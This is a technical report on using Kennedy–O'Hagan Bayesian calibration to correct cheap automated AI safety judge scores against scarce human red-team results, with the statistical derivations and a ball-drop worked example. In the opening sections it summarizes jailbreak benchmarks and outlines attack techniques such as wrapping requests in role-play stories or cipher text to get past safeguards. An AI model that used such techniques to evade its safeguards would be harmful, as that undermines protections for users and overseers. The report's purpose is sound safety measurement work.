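# Kennedy–O'Hagan calibration of automated AI safety evaluations against human red-team results

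## Many automated scores and few human red-team results

Kennedy–O'Hagan calibration is a statistical method for combining plentiful data from a biased source with scarce data from an accurate one. The statisticians Marc Kennedy and Anthony O'Hagan developed it in *Predicting the Output from a Complex Computer Code* (2000) and *Bayesian Calibration of Computer Models* (2001), for scientists who rely on computer simulations and can get only a few accurate results to compare with them. The method estimates the difference between the two sources, so the plentiful data remain useful despite their bias.

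AI safety testing also produces many automated scores and few human results. Testers want to know how often a system will give harmful help, or otherwise misbehave, when someone tries to make it do so. These deliberate attempts are called red teaming, and testers most trust the results when people carry out the attacks and other people judge which ones worked. That takes many hours of paid work. Programs can generate thousands of attacks, and language models can grade each response for less than a cent, but their scores differ from human scores by amounts that vary with the test. The target is the failure rate or severity that human red teamers and raters would find, and a proxy is any cheap automated score used in its place.

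### One evaluation from start to finish

A jailbreak benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons shows the usual steps. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a system's safeguards. In *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0*, Maple, Yucel and colleagues (2026) ran about 12,000 test prompts on twelve AI systems and kept those that had drawn an unsafe response from at least two systems but a safe one from most. Two people then chose 24 prompts for each of eleven hazards, including violent crime, hate and privacy, for a total of 264.

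The team sent every prompt to eight systems, first as written and then disguised by known attack techniques, such as a role-play story around the request. The responses were labelled by a judge, which is a language model or trained classifier that sorts responses into safe and unsafe. This judge was an ensemble that worked in stages. It checked for a refusal, decoded any text in cipher, and then gave two scores from 0 to 2, one for how far the response treated the hazardous behaviour as acceptable and one for how much practical help it offered. For most hazards, a 2 on either scale made the response a violation.

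The attack success rate is then the number of violating responses divided by the total number of responses to attack prompts. It was 18.65% across the eight systems, compared with 11.08% for the undisguised prompts. Other testers count goals instead of responses and score a goal as reached if any of, say, ten attempts succeeds, which yields a much higher figure for the same system. Some researchers count anything short of an explicit refusal as a successful jailbreak, while others require a response that achieves the harmful purpose. Maple and colleagues partly attribute their failure to reproduce some published rates to this difference.

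People labelled 859 responses, and the team used the labels to compare candidate judges and pick one. Nine reviewers independently labelled each of the first 40 responses, while each of the other 819 had only one reviewer. All 859 came from just 15 prompts, and two of the benchmark's attacks do not appear among them. The human check therefore covers a narrower range of conditions than the published score does. Conditions here are the features on which either kind of score may depend, namely hazard, attack type, language and the system under test.

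### Why the two sources differ

Those proportions are ordinary, even generous. In *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), a judge produced every reported rate and two authors checked 200 responses. *When Scanners Lie* (2026) also uses 200 human-labelled responses, all labelled by one author. A full automated scan in that study, with up to 100 prompts per attack category, cost about $15, plus about $5 for a stronger judge.

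*Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026) compares the costs of human and automated grading. A person needed about five hours to grade 47 items, at a cost of $300, while a language model graded the same number in ten seconds for $0.19. This cost ratio of roughly 1,500 to one applies only loosely to safety work, because the items were school essays and the graders were administrative assistants with no advanced expertise in writing. The paper estimates that using crowd workers would lower the ratio to about 400 to one. Using experts who can tell whether chemistry instructions would really work presumably raises it.

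Attacking takes even more human effort than labelling. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping* (2026), twenty people spent 45 minutes each and made 82 attempts in total, or between five and six per person-hour. Of these attempts, 52 succeeded, 16 failed and 14 were ambiguous. The automated system in *Redefining AI Red Teaming in the Agentic Era* (2026) ran 7,727 trials in about three hours. *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (2026) lists some human exercises with more than 1,000 participants, but an organisation can't repeat one of those for every new version of a model.

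Human red-team results deserve more trust than automated scores mostly because they are closer to what a safety claim is about, which is whether a determined person can get dangerous help from the system. To extend that trust to an automated judge, evaluators commonly collect some human labels, show that the judge agrees with them, and then report only the judge's scores. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, objects that good overall agreement can hide large local failures, and cites a study of empathic communication in which agreement between experts and language models ranged from 0.17 to 0.86 depending on the aspect they were rating. Kim would keep the human ratings as the quantity to estimate and use the judge's ratings as supporting data. Kennedy and O'Hagan give their two sources much the same roles.

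### Three things called a proxy

The word proxy covers three substitutions that call for different corrections.

In the simplest case, an automated judge replaces human raters. The judge and a person label the same responses, so any difference comes from the labelling, and each pair of labels is a direct observation of the judge's error. This substitution is therefore the easiest to study and has the most data.

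An automated attacker may also replace human attackers. The two then produce different prompts and responses, so an analyst can compare only totals, not individual items. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026), in *AI Security Leaderboard*, found 63 broadly effective jailbreaks of one model in 1,000 random trials and 385 in 500 expert-guided trials, yet the success rates of the two searches were highly correlated (r = 0.95) across ten pairings of model and hazard. An automated attacker can evidently misestimate how often attacks succeed and still show where they succeed most, and a fitted correction has the most to offer in that situation. However, the ten pairings come from only two models, both easy to break. Totals can also mislead. *The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) points out that human competitors range from experts to people who resubmit the same thing repeatedly, so their average understates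 what a skilled attacker can do. It also notes that a program that makes orders of magnitude more attempts is not necessarily a worse attacker.

The most ambitious substitution replaces a whole red-team exercise with a benchmark score. This changes the prompts, the attacker's persistence, the conversation's length and often the raters, all at once. NAAIMES (2026), an international network of AI measurement bodies, excludes red-team testing from its guidance on automated evaluations. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology, or NIST (2025), ran both kinds of test on the same applications in a pilot, and its example results give risk scores out of 10. A travel planner scored 0.72 on a handful of fixed prompts and 2.88 under human red teaming. A television guide meant to avoid spoilers scored 2.29 and 3.55. A meal planner scored higher on the fixed prompts, at 6.30, than under red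 teaming, at 3.39. NIST warns against comparing scores between applications, and the red-team scores also include the testers' own impressions, so the sizes of these gaps mean little. Their directions are more informative, because human annotators labelled the conversations in both kinds of test and an automated judge therefore can't have caused the reversal.

Human red-team results are also limited as a calibration target. NIST noted, in describing the same programme, that red teaming can't directly show whether harmful behaviour occurs in normal use. Even a perfectly corrected proxy would therefore recover only what red teamers would have found.

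### The simulator analogy and where it strains

In their 2000 paper, Kennedy and O'Hagan combined a few runs of a complex, slow computer code with many runs of a simpler, faster one, using two versions of an oil reservoir simulator as their example. Their 2001 paper replaced the slow code with physical observations, using data from a radiation release at Tomsk in Siberia. In safety testing, the automated score corresponds to the fast code, and the human red-team result corresponds to the slow code or the physical observations. The discrepancy is the systematic difference between the automated score and the red-team result, and it can vary with the conditions.

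The analogy is imperfect in several ways. A simulator is based on physics, so its errors may change gradually from one condition to the next, but a judge has no comparable basis. Maple and colleagues had to drop one of their twelve attacks from the analysis because of a limitation in the judge, and no law of nature relates how the judge handles that attack to how it handles the other eleven.

Simulators also tend to produce continuous quantities, such as a pressure or a dose, while safety labels are often yes or no. One such label gives very little information about the underlying probability of failure.

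Whether a response is unsafe is partly a matter of judgement, whereas a noisy stopwatch reading scatters around a time that exists whatever the experimenter believes. The nine reviewers in the MLCommons exercise reached a reliability of 0.88 on the final verdict (1 would be perfect), but only 0.54 and 0.63 on the two component scores that lead to it. NIST's annotators, asked whether an application had broken its rules, answered yes 185 times, no 445 times, and "unable to determine" 111 times. If an analyst estimates the discrepancy from one reviewer's labels, the estimate will include that reviewer's habits as well as the judge's errors.

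*LABO* (2026) uses the Kennedy–O'Hagan form to choose laboratory experiments, with a language model as the low-fidelity source. In a task on flow batteries, the model's predictions correlated with the real measurements at r = 0.81. The target was a physical measurement, so the problem with human labels did not arise.

### The statistical vocabulary

A falling ball illustrates most of the terms. *Calibration and Sensitivity*, a chapter of Robert Gramacy's textbook on statistical stand-ins for simulators, uses measurements from two researchers who dropped wiffle balls (light plastic balls full of holes) 63 times from 21 heights. The fast simulator is the school formula for fall time, which depends on height and the strength of gravity and ignores air resistance.

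A Gaussian process is a probability distribution over functions in which a function's values at nearby inputs are correlated. A ball dropped from 1.6 metres should take nearly as long to fall as one dropped from 1.5 metres, so measuring one fall time helps predict the other. It helps less in predicting the fall time from 3 metres. The researchers had no measurements between 2 and 2.5 metres, but a Gaussian process fitted to their data still gives predictions there, with more uncertainty than at the heights they measured. In safety testing, the gap might be a language in which nobody has collected human labels.

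A prior is a probability distribution that expresses what someone believes before seeing the data, and the posterior is that distribution updated with the data. Gramacy treats the strength of gravity as unknown and starts with a prior that makes every value from 6 to 14 metres per second squared equally plausible. After the 63 drops, the most probable value is 7.39, although the true value is about 9.8. Air resistance slowed the balls, but the formula leaves it out, so the formula could only match the slower fall with weaker gravity. Similarly, when someone adjusts a judge's threshold to match human labels, the best-fitting threshold may be compensating for a fault somewhere else.

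Bias is error that persists however much data one collects, and variance is scatter that shrinks with more data. Suppose 10% of a system's responses are truly unsafe and an over-sensitive judge flags 20%. With 10,000 responses, the judge's figure has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of only 0.4 percentage points, but it is ten points too high, and scoring another million responses would not correct that. An estimate from accurate human labels on 100 randomly sampled responses has no bias but a standard error of 3 points. Analysts want to combine the judge's low variance with the human labels' low bias.

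Calibration has two meanings. For Kennedy and O'Hagan, it means fitting a model to observed data by adjusting its parameters, and calibrating a judge similarly means fitting it to trusted human labels. In forecasting, it means that stated probabilities match how often events occur, so a weather forecaster is well calibrated if it rains on about 70% of the days given a 70% chance of rain. The MLCommons judge's makers describe it as calibrated against human labels, but the forecasting meaning can't apply to it because it returns a yes or no with no stated confidence. From here on, this report uses calibration in the Kennedy–O'Hagan sense.

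Testers need to know how far they can generalize from a small set of human labels. If a judge's flag rate is ten percentage points too high on the 200 responses that people checked, can an analyst subtract ten points everywhere, or does the error vary too much between hazards, languages and attacks? Are there cases where even unlimited data of the same kind would leave the discrepancy undetermined? Testers also need to know how many hours of human work a judge of a given quality saves, and what human attackers find that relabelling automated results could not reveal. By the time analysts fit a correction, the developer may have released a new model, attackers may have changed their methods, and the testers may have switched judges, so they also need to know whether the correction still holds.

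## How the Kennedy–O'Hagan models combine cheap and expensive data

Kennedy and O'Hagan published two models, one in 2000 and one in 2001, though people often speak of them as one. The 2000 model links two computer codes, each of which always returns the same number for the same inputs. The 2001 model links a code to physical measurements, which contain noise, and the code may have settings whose best values nobody knows. The 2000 model is simpler, and the 2001 model reuses most of it.

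### Interpolating with a Gaussian process

Both models use Gaussian processes to describe functions that nobody can afford to evaluate everywhere. Collins, Huerta and colleagues (2026), in *A Review of Bayesian Surrogate Modeling for High-Dimensional Computer Simulations*, give the exact definition: for any finite set of inputs, the function's values there have a joint normal distribution. A mean function $m(x)$ and a covariance function $k(x,x')$ fix that distribution completely. One common covariance function is

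$$k(x,x') = \sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{\ell^2}\right).$$

Here $\sigma^2$ sets how far the function typically varies from its mean, and the lengthscale $\ell$ sets how far apart two input points must be before the function's values there are only weakly correlated. If the function has several input variables, each can have its own lengthscale.

You can put a probability distribution on the output of a deterministic program to describe your uncertainty before you see the result. Hankin (2005), in *Introducing BACCO, an R Bundle for Bayesian Analysis of Computer Code Output*, suggests imagining yourself at a terminal, waiting for a run to finish. The code and its inputs already determine the answer, but you don't know it yet.

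Suppose someone has run the code once, at $x_1$, and got the output $y_1$. The standard rule for joint normal variables then gives a predicted mean and variance at an untried point $x_*$:

$$\text{mean} = m(x_*) + \frac{k(x_*,x_1)}{k(x_1,x_1)}\,\bigl(y_1 - m(x_1)\bigr), \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - \frac{k(x_*,x_1)^2}{k(x_1,x_1)}.$$

If the run came out higher than expected, the prediction nearby goes up too, by a fraction that shrinks with distance. With $n$ runs, the covariances among them form an $n \times n$ matrix $K$, their covariances with the new point form a vector $k_*$, and the rule becomes

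$$\text{mean} = m(x_*) + k_*^\top K^{-1}(y - m), \qquad \text{variance} = k(x_*,x_*) - k_*^\top K^{-1}k_*.$$

Once the covariance function is fixed, the variance depends only on the inputs of the runs, not their outputs, so an analyst can calculate how much a further run would reduce the variance before doing it. The main practical drawback is that the computing time for the matrix inversion grows with the cube of $n$.

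### The 2000 model: a cheap code and an accurate one

Call the cheap code's output $z_L(x)$ and the accurate code's output $z_H(x)$, for low and high fidelity. Kennedy and O'Hagan link them by

$$z_H(x) = \rho\, z_L(x) + \delta(x).$$

The scale factor $\rho$ is a single number, and the discrepancy $\delta(x)$ is a function of the conditions. The model represents the cheap code and the discrepancy as independent Gaussian processes.

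This equation follows from an assumption about what cheap runs can reveal. Suppose you want to predict the accurate code at $x$ and already have the cheap code's output at $x$. The Markov assumption is that cheap runs at any other points would then add nothing. In symbols,

$$\operatorname{Cov}\bigl(z_H(x),\, z_L(x') \mid z_L(x)\bigr) = 0 \quad \text{for every } x' \neq x.$$

The derivation takes only a few lines. Let $k_L$ be the covariance function of the cheap code, and define $\rho$ as $\operatorname{Cov}(z_H(x), z_L(x))/k_L(x,x)$, the slope of the best straight-line prediction of $z_H(x)$ from $z_L(x)$. For joint normal variables, the conditional covariance above equals $\operatorname{Cov}(z_H(x), z_L(x')) - \rho\,k_L(x,x')$. Setting it to zero gives

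$$\operatorname{Cov}(z_H(x), z_L(x')) = \rho\, k_L(x,x').$$

The remainder $\delta(x) = z_H(x) - \rho z_L(x)$ has covariance $\rho k_L(x,x') - \rho k_L(x,x') = 0$ with $z_L(x')$ at every $x'$. Since the variables are jointly normal, zero covariance means that $\delta$ is independent of $z_L$.

This argument does not require $\rho$ to be the same at every $x$. Kennedy and O'Hagan kept it constant, but Le Gratiet (2012), in *Recursive co-kriging model for Design of Computer experiments*, let it vary with $x$ and found this worthwhile for a hydrodynamic simulator.

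The Markov assumption can easily be false. Suppose a cheap flood model gets the shape of a flood right but runs an hour late. The true water level at noon is then the model's level at one o'clock, so the one o'clock output is extremely informative about noon, even when the noon output is already known. The Kennedy–O'Hagan equation can still be fitted to this model, but the delay would appear as an irregular discrepancy rather than something that can be corrected by shifting the output by an hour. The independence assumption is also restrictive. $\rho$ can absorb an error proportional to the cheap model's output, but the equation can't represent a more complicated relationship between the error and the output.

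### Predicting the accurate code at an untried point

To predict, one needs the covariance between every pair of outputs. All of them follow from the equation. With $k_\delta$ as the covariance function of the discrepancy,

$$\begin{aligned}
\operatorname{Cov}(z_L(x), z_L(x')) &= k_L(x,x'),\\
\operatorname{Cov}(z_H(x), z_L(x')) &= \rho\, k_L(x,x'),\\
\operatorname{Cov}(z_H(x), z_H(x')) &= \rho^2 k_L(x,x') + k_\delta(x,x').
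\end{aligned}$$

In the last line, expanding the product of $(\rho z_L + \delta)$ at the two points gives four terms, and the two that mix $z_L$ with $\delta$ vanish because $z_L$ and $\delta$ are independent.

Geostatisticians call Gaussian process prediction kriging, and they call its extension to several related outputs co-kriging. Co-kriging puts all the data into one long list, cheap outputs first, and applies the same rule as before. Le Gratiet (2011), in *Bayesian analysis of hierarchical multi-fidelity codes*, writes out the two-code case. If $D_L$ and $D_H$ are the sets of points at which the cheap and accurate codes have been run, the covariance matrix of the whole list is

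$$V = \begin{pmatrix} k_L(D_L,D_L) & \rho\, k_L(D_L,D_H)\\ \rho\, k_L(D_H,D_L) & \rho^2 k_L(D_H,D_H) + k_\delta(D_H,D_H)\end{pmatrix}.$$

Let $t$ hold the covariances between $z_H(x_*)$ and each item on the list, $z$ the observed outputs and $\mu$ their prior means. Let $m_L$ and $m_\delta$ be the prior means of the cheap code and the discrepancy. Then

$$\begin{aligned}
\text{mean} &= \rho\, m_L(x_*) + m_\delta(x_*) + t^\top V^{-1}(z - \mu),\\
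\text{variance} &= \rho^2 k_L(x_*,x_*) + k_\delta(x_*,x_*) - t^\top V^{-1}t.
\end{aligned}$$

An example with invented numbers shows how much this can help. Suppose $\rho$ is 0.9. The cheap code's output has mean 60 and standard deviation 10, and the discrepancy has mean 0 and standard deviation 3. The one accurate run, at $x_1$, returned 48. For both the cheap code and the discrepancy, values at $x_1$ and $x_*$ have a correlation of 0.5.

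Without any cheap runs, the best prediction at $x_*$ is 51, with a standard deviation of 8.2. Suppose the cheap code returned 50 at $x_1$ and 65 at $x_*$. The discrepancy at $x_1$ must be $48 - 0.9 \times 50 = 3$. Half of that carries over to $x_*$, so the prediction becomes $0.9 \times 65 + 1.5 = 60$, and the standard deviation drops to 2.6.

If the cheap code had not been run at $x_*$ itself, but nearby runs gave an estimate of 65 for its output with a standard deviation of 2, the prediction of the accurate output would still be 60, with a standard deviation of 3.2. More cheap runs could reduce that to 2.6 at best, because the remaining uncertainty is about the discrepancy, which only accurate runs can reduce. Far from any accurate run, the correlation falls to zero and the prediction reverts to the scaled cheap output plus the average discrepancy, with the discrepancy's full standard deviation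 of 3.

These figures assume that $\rho$, the means, variances and correlations are known. In practice the analyst has to estimate them, often from few accurate runs. Le Gratiet warns in the 2011 paper that a non-Bayesian analysis may therefore understate the variance of its predictions. The 2012 paper gives formulas for the mean and variance that average over the uncertainty in $\rho$, the trends and the variance parameters.

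### Nested designs and a faster formulation

A code's design is the set of points at which the analyst runs it. Two designs are nested if the analyst runs the cheap code at every point where they run the accurate code, so that $D_H$ is a subset of $D_L$. The model doesn't require nesting, but it makes estimation much easier.

In a nested design, each accurate output is paired with a cheap output at the same point, so $\rho$ can be estimated by regressing the accurate outputs on the cheap ones. The slope is $\rho$, the intercept is the average discrepancy, and the scatter around the line shows how much the discrepancy varies. The regression has to allow for correlation between nearby points, but Le Gratiet shows that it still has a closed-form solution. The estimation also separates into two parts, because the cheap runs alone determine the parameters of the cheap code, and the pairs determine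 $\rho$ and the parameters of the discrepancy. Without nesting, the analyst would have to compare some accurate outputs with predicted cheap outputs, and the prediction errors would affect the estimate of the discrepancy.

The 2012 paper carries the separation through to prediction. One first fits an ordinary Gaussian process to the cheap runs, which gives a mean $\mu_L(x)$ and variance $s_L^2(x)$ at any point. A second Gaussian process, fitted to the differences $z_H - \rho z_L$ at the accurate points, gives $\mu_\delta(x)$ and $s_\delta^2(x)$. The predictions for the accurate code are then

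$$\mu_H(x) = \rho\,\mu_L(x) + \mu_\delta(x), \qquad s_H^2(x) = \rho^2 s_L^2(x) + s_\delta^2(x).$$

Le Gratiet proves that, with nested designs and the same parameter values, the recursive mean and variance are identical to those from the full co-kriging matrix. The recursion also works for a longer chain of codes, each more accurate than the last, and gives a prediction for every code in the chain.

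The gain in speed depends on how the runs are divided between the two codes. With 500 runs of each, the original method inverts a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix, while the recursive one inverts two 500 × 500 matrices. This takes about a quarter of the time if inversion time grows with the cube of matrix size. With 1,000 cheap runs and 50 accurate ones, the saving is only about 14%, because the cheap runs account for most of the computation in both methods. When the numbers of runs are very unequal, the recursive method's other advantages probably matter more. Its smaller matrices are less prone to numerical trouble, and it splits the variance into two parts, which lets the analyst see whether it would be better to add cheap runs or accurate ones.

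### The 2001 model: a code and field observations

Statisticians in this area call the physical measurements field observations. In the 2001 model, observation $z_i$, taken under conditions $x_i$, satisfies

$$z_i = \rho\,\eta(x_i, \theta) + \delta(x_i) + e_i.$$

The function $\eta$ is the code, $\theta$ is the best setting of its tuning parameters, and $e_i$ is measurement error, assumed to be independent and normally distributed. Hankin applies the model to C-GOLDSTEIN, a climate simulator, where the conditions are latitude and longitude and the tuning parameters are sixteen adjustable inputs. An analyst can run the code with any values of those inputs, but the equation for the real temperatures contains only one unknown setting, $\theta$.

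Scientists had long tuned codes by hand or by least squares, which picks the setting with the smallest total squared difference between the code's output and the observations. Hankin lists some problems with least squares. It needs a very large number of code runs, at exactly the places where measurements exist. It also treats the errors at neighbouring places as unrelated, although a code whose predictions are too warm in Paris is probably too warm in Brussels as well. And it produces a single best setting, which people then treat as certain. Kennedy and O'Hagan claim two improvements. Their predictions allow for the remaining uncertainty about $\theta$, and they try to correct for errors that persist even at the best setting.

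If the code is wrong at every setting, it is not obvious what a "true" $\theta$ means. Kennedy and O'Hagan, whom Hankin quotes, treat it like the true coefficients in a regression, as the value that best represents the data given the assumptions about the errors. A different assumption about the discrepancy can therefore change the true $\theta$, even when the parameter has a physical name such as gravity.

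The discrepancy $\delta(x)$ and the measurement error $e$ both make the data differ from the code's output, but only $e$ changes when someone repeats a measurement under the same conditions. The spread among repeats is therefore a direct estimate of how much $e$ varies.

Many later versions set $\rho$ to 1. One of them, from Goh, Bingham and colleagues' *Prediction and Computer Model Calibration Using Outputs From Multifidelity Simulators*, joins the two papers' models to combine a fast code, a slow code and field data on radiative shocks. It models the slow code as the fast code plus a discrepancy, and reality as the slow code plus a second discrepancy. The first discrepancy depends on the conditions and on the slow code's tuning parameters, which an analyst can vary when running the code. The second depends only on the conditions, because nobody can vary those parameters in the real process.

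### Fitting the 2001 model step by step

The analyst first runs the code with varied combinations of conditions and tuning values, then fits a Gaussian process to the outputs. This process is an emulator, a fast statistical stand-in for the code. The climate model C-GOLDSTEIN takes 12 to 24 hours per run. Hankin trained an emulator on 27 runs, and it predicted the global average air temperature in the remaining runs to within about 0.1°C, in about a tenth of a second. The analyst can skip this step if the code is already fast.

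Next comes a candidate value of $\theta$. The analyst computes what the emulator predicts at each field point under that candidate and subtracts, which leaves the residuals

$$d_i(\theta) = z_i - \rho\,\hat\eta(x_i,\theta).$$

Every candidate gives a different set of residuals. If the candidate were right and the emulator perfect, they would consist of discrepancy plus noise. The model therefore gives them a joint normal distribution with covariance matrix $\Sigma$, whose entries are $k_\delta(x_i,x_j)$, with the noise variance $\sigma_e^2$ added along the diagonal. With a zero-mean discrepancy, the log-likelihood of the candidate is, up to a constant,

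$$\log L(\theta) = -\tfrac12 \log|\Sigma| - \tfrac12\, d(\theta)^\top \Sigma^{-1} d(\theta).$$

This formula depends on the pattern of the residuals as well as their size, whereas least squares depends only on their size. Large residuals that change smoothly with $x$ can be more probable than smaller ones that jump around, because the Gaussian process models the discrepancy as smooth. As Gramacy stresses in *Calibration and Sensitivity*, the method picks the $\theta$ whose errors are easiest to correct, so the code's uncorrected predictions at that $\theta$ may be less accurate than they would be at another.

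The version above treats the emulator's predictions as exact. Kennedy and O'Hagan's full version accounts for uncertainty about the code's output at inputs where it was not run, by computing the joint likelihood of the code runs and the field observations. The covariance matrix has the same blocks as $V$ in the 2000 model, except that the field points now include the candidate $\theta$ as an extra input and the noise variance is added to the diagonal of the field block.

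Multiplying the likelihood by a prior for $\theta$ gives the posterior, up to a constant that is hard to compute. The Metropolis–Hastings algorithm samples from the posterior without computing this constant. At each step, it proposes a random move from the current value of $\theta$ to a new one and divides the posterior density at the new value by the density at the current one, which cancels the constant. If the new value has a higher density, the algorithm moves there. Otherwise it moves with probability equal to the ratio, and if it doesn't move, it records the current value again. This rule applies when a proposed move is as likely as its reverse. After many steps, the share of recorded values in any region approximates the posterior probability of that region.

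To predict a new observation, the analyst computes a predictive distribution for each sampled $\theta$ and averages these distributions. The spread of the averaged distribution includes uncertainty about $\theta$, the code's output, the discrepancy and the measurement error. Hankin used a variant on the climate data, with observed temperatures at about seven places and about 100 code runs. Hankin drew 10,000 settings from the prior, predicted the temperature in Northern Europe for each, and weighted each prediction by how well its setting fitted the observations. The weighting lowered the median prediction by about one degree.

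"All sources of uncertainty" is still a slight exaggeration. The variances, lengthscales and $\rho$ are uncertain too, but Kennedy and O'Hagan estimated them in stages and then held them fixed. They estimated the emulator's lengthscales from the code runs alone, then the remaining quantities with the field data, before inferring $\theta$.

Hankin tested the staged procedure on artificial data that satisfied every assumption, with 74 code runs and 78 field observations. The true values of the tuning parameters $\theta$ were 0.90, 0.10 and 0.30. Given the true variances and lengthscales, the procedure estimated 0.88, 0.09 and 0.24. When it also had to estimate the variances and lengthscales, it produced 0.78, 0.13 and 0.40. When they were fixed in advance at wrong values, it produced 0.51, 0.22 and 0.71. The estimates of $\theta$ therefore depend a good deal on the values at which the variances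 and lengthscales are fixed, and many applications have fewer than 78 observations.

### Keeping field data out of the emulator

In the full version, field observations influence the emulator as well as $\theta$ and $\delta$. This follows from Bayes' theorem, and it can help when the code is so slow that there are only a few runs, because each observation then adds some information about the code. But the observations inform the emulator only through the assumed discrepancy. If that assumption is poor, fitting the model can shift the estimate of the code's output to account for part of the gap between code and reality, even though the code's output does not depend on reality.

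Bayarri, Berger and Liu (2009), in *Modularization in Bayesian analysis, with emphasis on analysis of computer models*, treat this as an example of a general problem, in which a suspect source of information has too much influence on the others. According to Gramacy, they showed with a simple example that the full fit can produce an emulator that doesn't match the code's runs. Their remedy, modularisation, is to fit the emulator to the code runs alone, then hold it fixed while inferring $\theta$ and the discrepancy from the field data. Kennedy and O'Hagan's staged estimation is only partly modular, because the field data still affect the emulator's predictions of the code's output, though not the choice of its lengthscales.

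Gramacy adds some practical reasons to prefer a modular fit. The full version has to work with a matrix that covers both data sets, and it can compensate for a bad emulator with an odd $\theta$ and a large discrepancy. A modular fit is easier to check, since one can test the emulator against held-out code runs before bringing in any field data. It discards some information, but the loss should be small when code runs are plentiful, because the field data would then barely improve the emulator.

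Modularisation also lets the analyst estimate $\theta$ without sampling. For each candidate $\theta$, the analyst fits the best Gaussian process to the residuals, and a standard optimiser searches for the $\theta$ that gives the highest likelihood weighted by the prior. Refitting with some observations left out roughly indicates the uncertainty.

### The ball-drop experiment

The wiffle-ball example applies the whole method to one small problem. The 63 observations are three drops from each height, and the code is the school formula $t = \sqrt{2h/g}$, where $t$ is fall time, $h$ is height and $g$ is gravity. The formula takes almost no time to compute, but *Calibration and Sensitivity* treats it as slow to run and allows only 21 runs, spread over heights and values of $g$.

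A Gaussian process fitted to the drops alone gave a curve that Gramacy considered too wiggly, and its predictions were very uncertain in the gap between 2 and 2.5 metres. The modular Kennedy–O'Hagan fit was smoother and had narrow error bars even across the gap, because the formula supplied the general shape there.

The fit gave the low value of $g$ reported earlier, 7.39. With gravity that weak, the formula on its own clearly overestimates the fall times, so the estimated discrepancy is mostly negative to compensate. The correction is largest at middle heights and close to zero at the lowest and highest. Gramacy also fitted the formula without a discrepancy, so that only $g$ and random noise could account for the data. This gave 8.21, which is closer to the true 9.8 than the estimate with a discrepancy.

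Including the discrepancy did improve the predictions, though. Gramacy left out each drop in turn, refitted both versions to the other 62, and scored the prediction for the missing one. The score is higher when the prediction is close to the measurement, and lower when the prediction is overconfident or its error bars are needlessly wide. The average score was 4.187 with the discrepancy and 3.981 without it. That difference is about what you would get by shrinking every predictive standard deviation by 10% with no loss of reliability.

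Gramacy also preferred the first version's error bars, because its 90% intervals missed only two drops, while the second version's missed six. But 90% intervals should miss about six of 63 drops, so by that standard the second version's intervals were about right and the first version's were, if anything, too wide. The test is also fairly easy. When one drop is left out, two others from the same height remain in the data, so a good score shows that the method predicts well at heights where it already has measurements, but is little evidence of how well it predicts in the gap. Leaving out all three drops from a height at once would have been a harder and more relevant test.

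Finally, Gramacy ran the full Bayesian version, with a broad prior that allowed $g$ to be anywhere from 0 to 22. The sampler took 10,000 steps, equivalent to about 650 independent draws because successive values are correlated. The most probable value of $g$ was 7.26, but the posterior was not much narrower than the prior, because almost any reasonable value of $g$ could fit the measurements if the discrepancy changed to match. The fall-time predictions can still be accurate, because each sampled value of $g$ has its own discrepancy, and only the sum of the simulator's output and that discrepancy has to agree with the measurements.

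## Writing a safety evaluation as a Kennedy–O'Hagan model

The ball-drop experiment had one condition, height, and its measurements were times in seconds. In a safety evaluation, most conditions are labels such as "fraud" or "Chinese", and the measurements are verdicts of safe or unsafe. The Kennedy–O'Hagan structure still applies, but some of its parts need changing.

| Symbol | Ball drop | Safety evaluation |
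|---|---|---|
| $x$ | height | hazard category, attack type, language and tested model |
| cheap source | school formula for fall time | the judge's score |
| $\theta$ | strength of gravity | the judge's threshold, rubric or prompt |
| $\delta(x)$ | error from ignoring air resistance | the judge's systematic error under conditions $x$ |
| $e$ | timing error | rater noise and sampling noise |

### Choosing the judge's settings

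The meaning of $\theta$ changes most. It is now a setting the analyst chooses, such as the judge's threshold, rather than a physical constant like gravity with a true value to discover. Rerunning the judge on every human-labelled response at each setting is also practical, so the analyst doesn't need an emulator. It makes sense to choose $\theta$ first, hold it fixed, and then estimate the discrepancy $\delta$, which amounts to using the 2000 model with noise added to the human labels. The estimated $\delta$ applies only to that setting, so anyone who rewrites the rubric has to estimate it again.

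Salinas, Swelam and Hutter (2025), in *Tuning LLM Judge Design Decisions for 1/1000 of the Cost*, searched for good settings for language-model judges that pick the better of two chatbot answers. They tested 4,480 configurations, combining seven language models, four temperatures (which control how random the output is), 80 prompts, and the choice of whether to show each pair in both orders. They scored every configuration by its agreement with human preferences on 400 comparisons, then rescored the best 1,200 on 1,200 comparisons and the best 400 on 3,548. The search cost about $2,000, while the methods of two standard benchmarks would have cost an estimated $2 million. The judge's required answer format mattered almost as much as the choice of language model.

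The multi-fidelity search uses a smaller sample of the same human labels as its low-fidelity source. A score from 400 comparisons is noisier than one from 3,548 but has no systematic error, so there is no discrepancy to model. Even after tuning, the best large judge matched people on only 49% of held-out comparisons, compared with 33% for random guessing and 42% for always picking the longer answer.

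If the results will be corrected afterwards, a prompt with consistent errors can be better than one that agrees with people more often. Suppose a strict prompt wrongly flags 15% of responses in every category and misses nothing, while a lenient prompt wrongly flags 10% in half the categories and misses 10% in the other half. The lenient prompt agrees with people more often, but the strict one is easier to correct because its error is the same in every category, so the analyst can pool all the labels to estimate it.

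Good settings can still leave a discrepancy that varies with $x$. In *Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input* (2026), researchers tuned a judge's prompt on 540 human-labelled texts and held out another 108. After tuning, two judges still rated fluency lower than the human annotators did, by an average of 0.50 and 0.72 points, and the gap varied by language.

### Noise in the human labels

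Several kinds of noise go into $e$. Raters disagree about the same response, the tested system may answer the same prompt differently, and the prompts are only a sample of those testers could have used. Testers can measure this noise by having another rater judge a response or by sending a prompt again.

Repeating the same prompts can change an evaluation's result a lot. In *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior* (2025), an AI agent passed 17 of 27 web-search questions in a single run, but repeated runs suggested that it would pass only about six of them more than 90% of the time.

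*BayesJudge* (2026) models rater noise with a table of probabilities for each human rater, showing how that person labels an item given the true verdict. It also includes a term for a judge's tendency to favour the first of two answers. Swapping the answers reverses the sign of that term, so the analyst can separate the tendency from real differences in quality.

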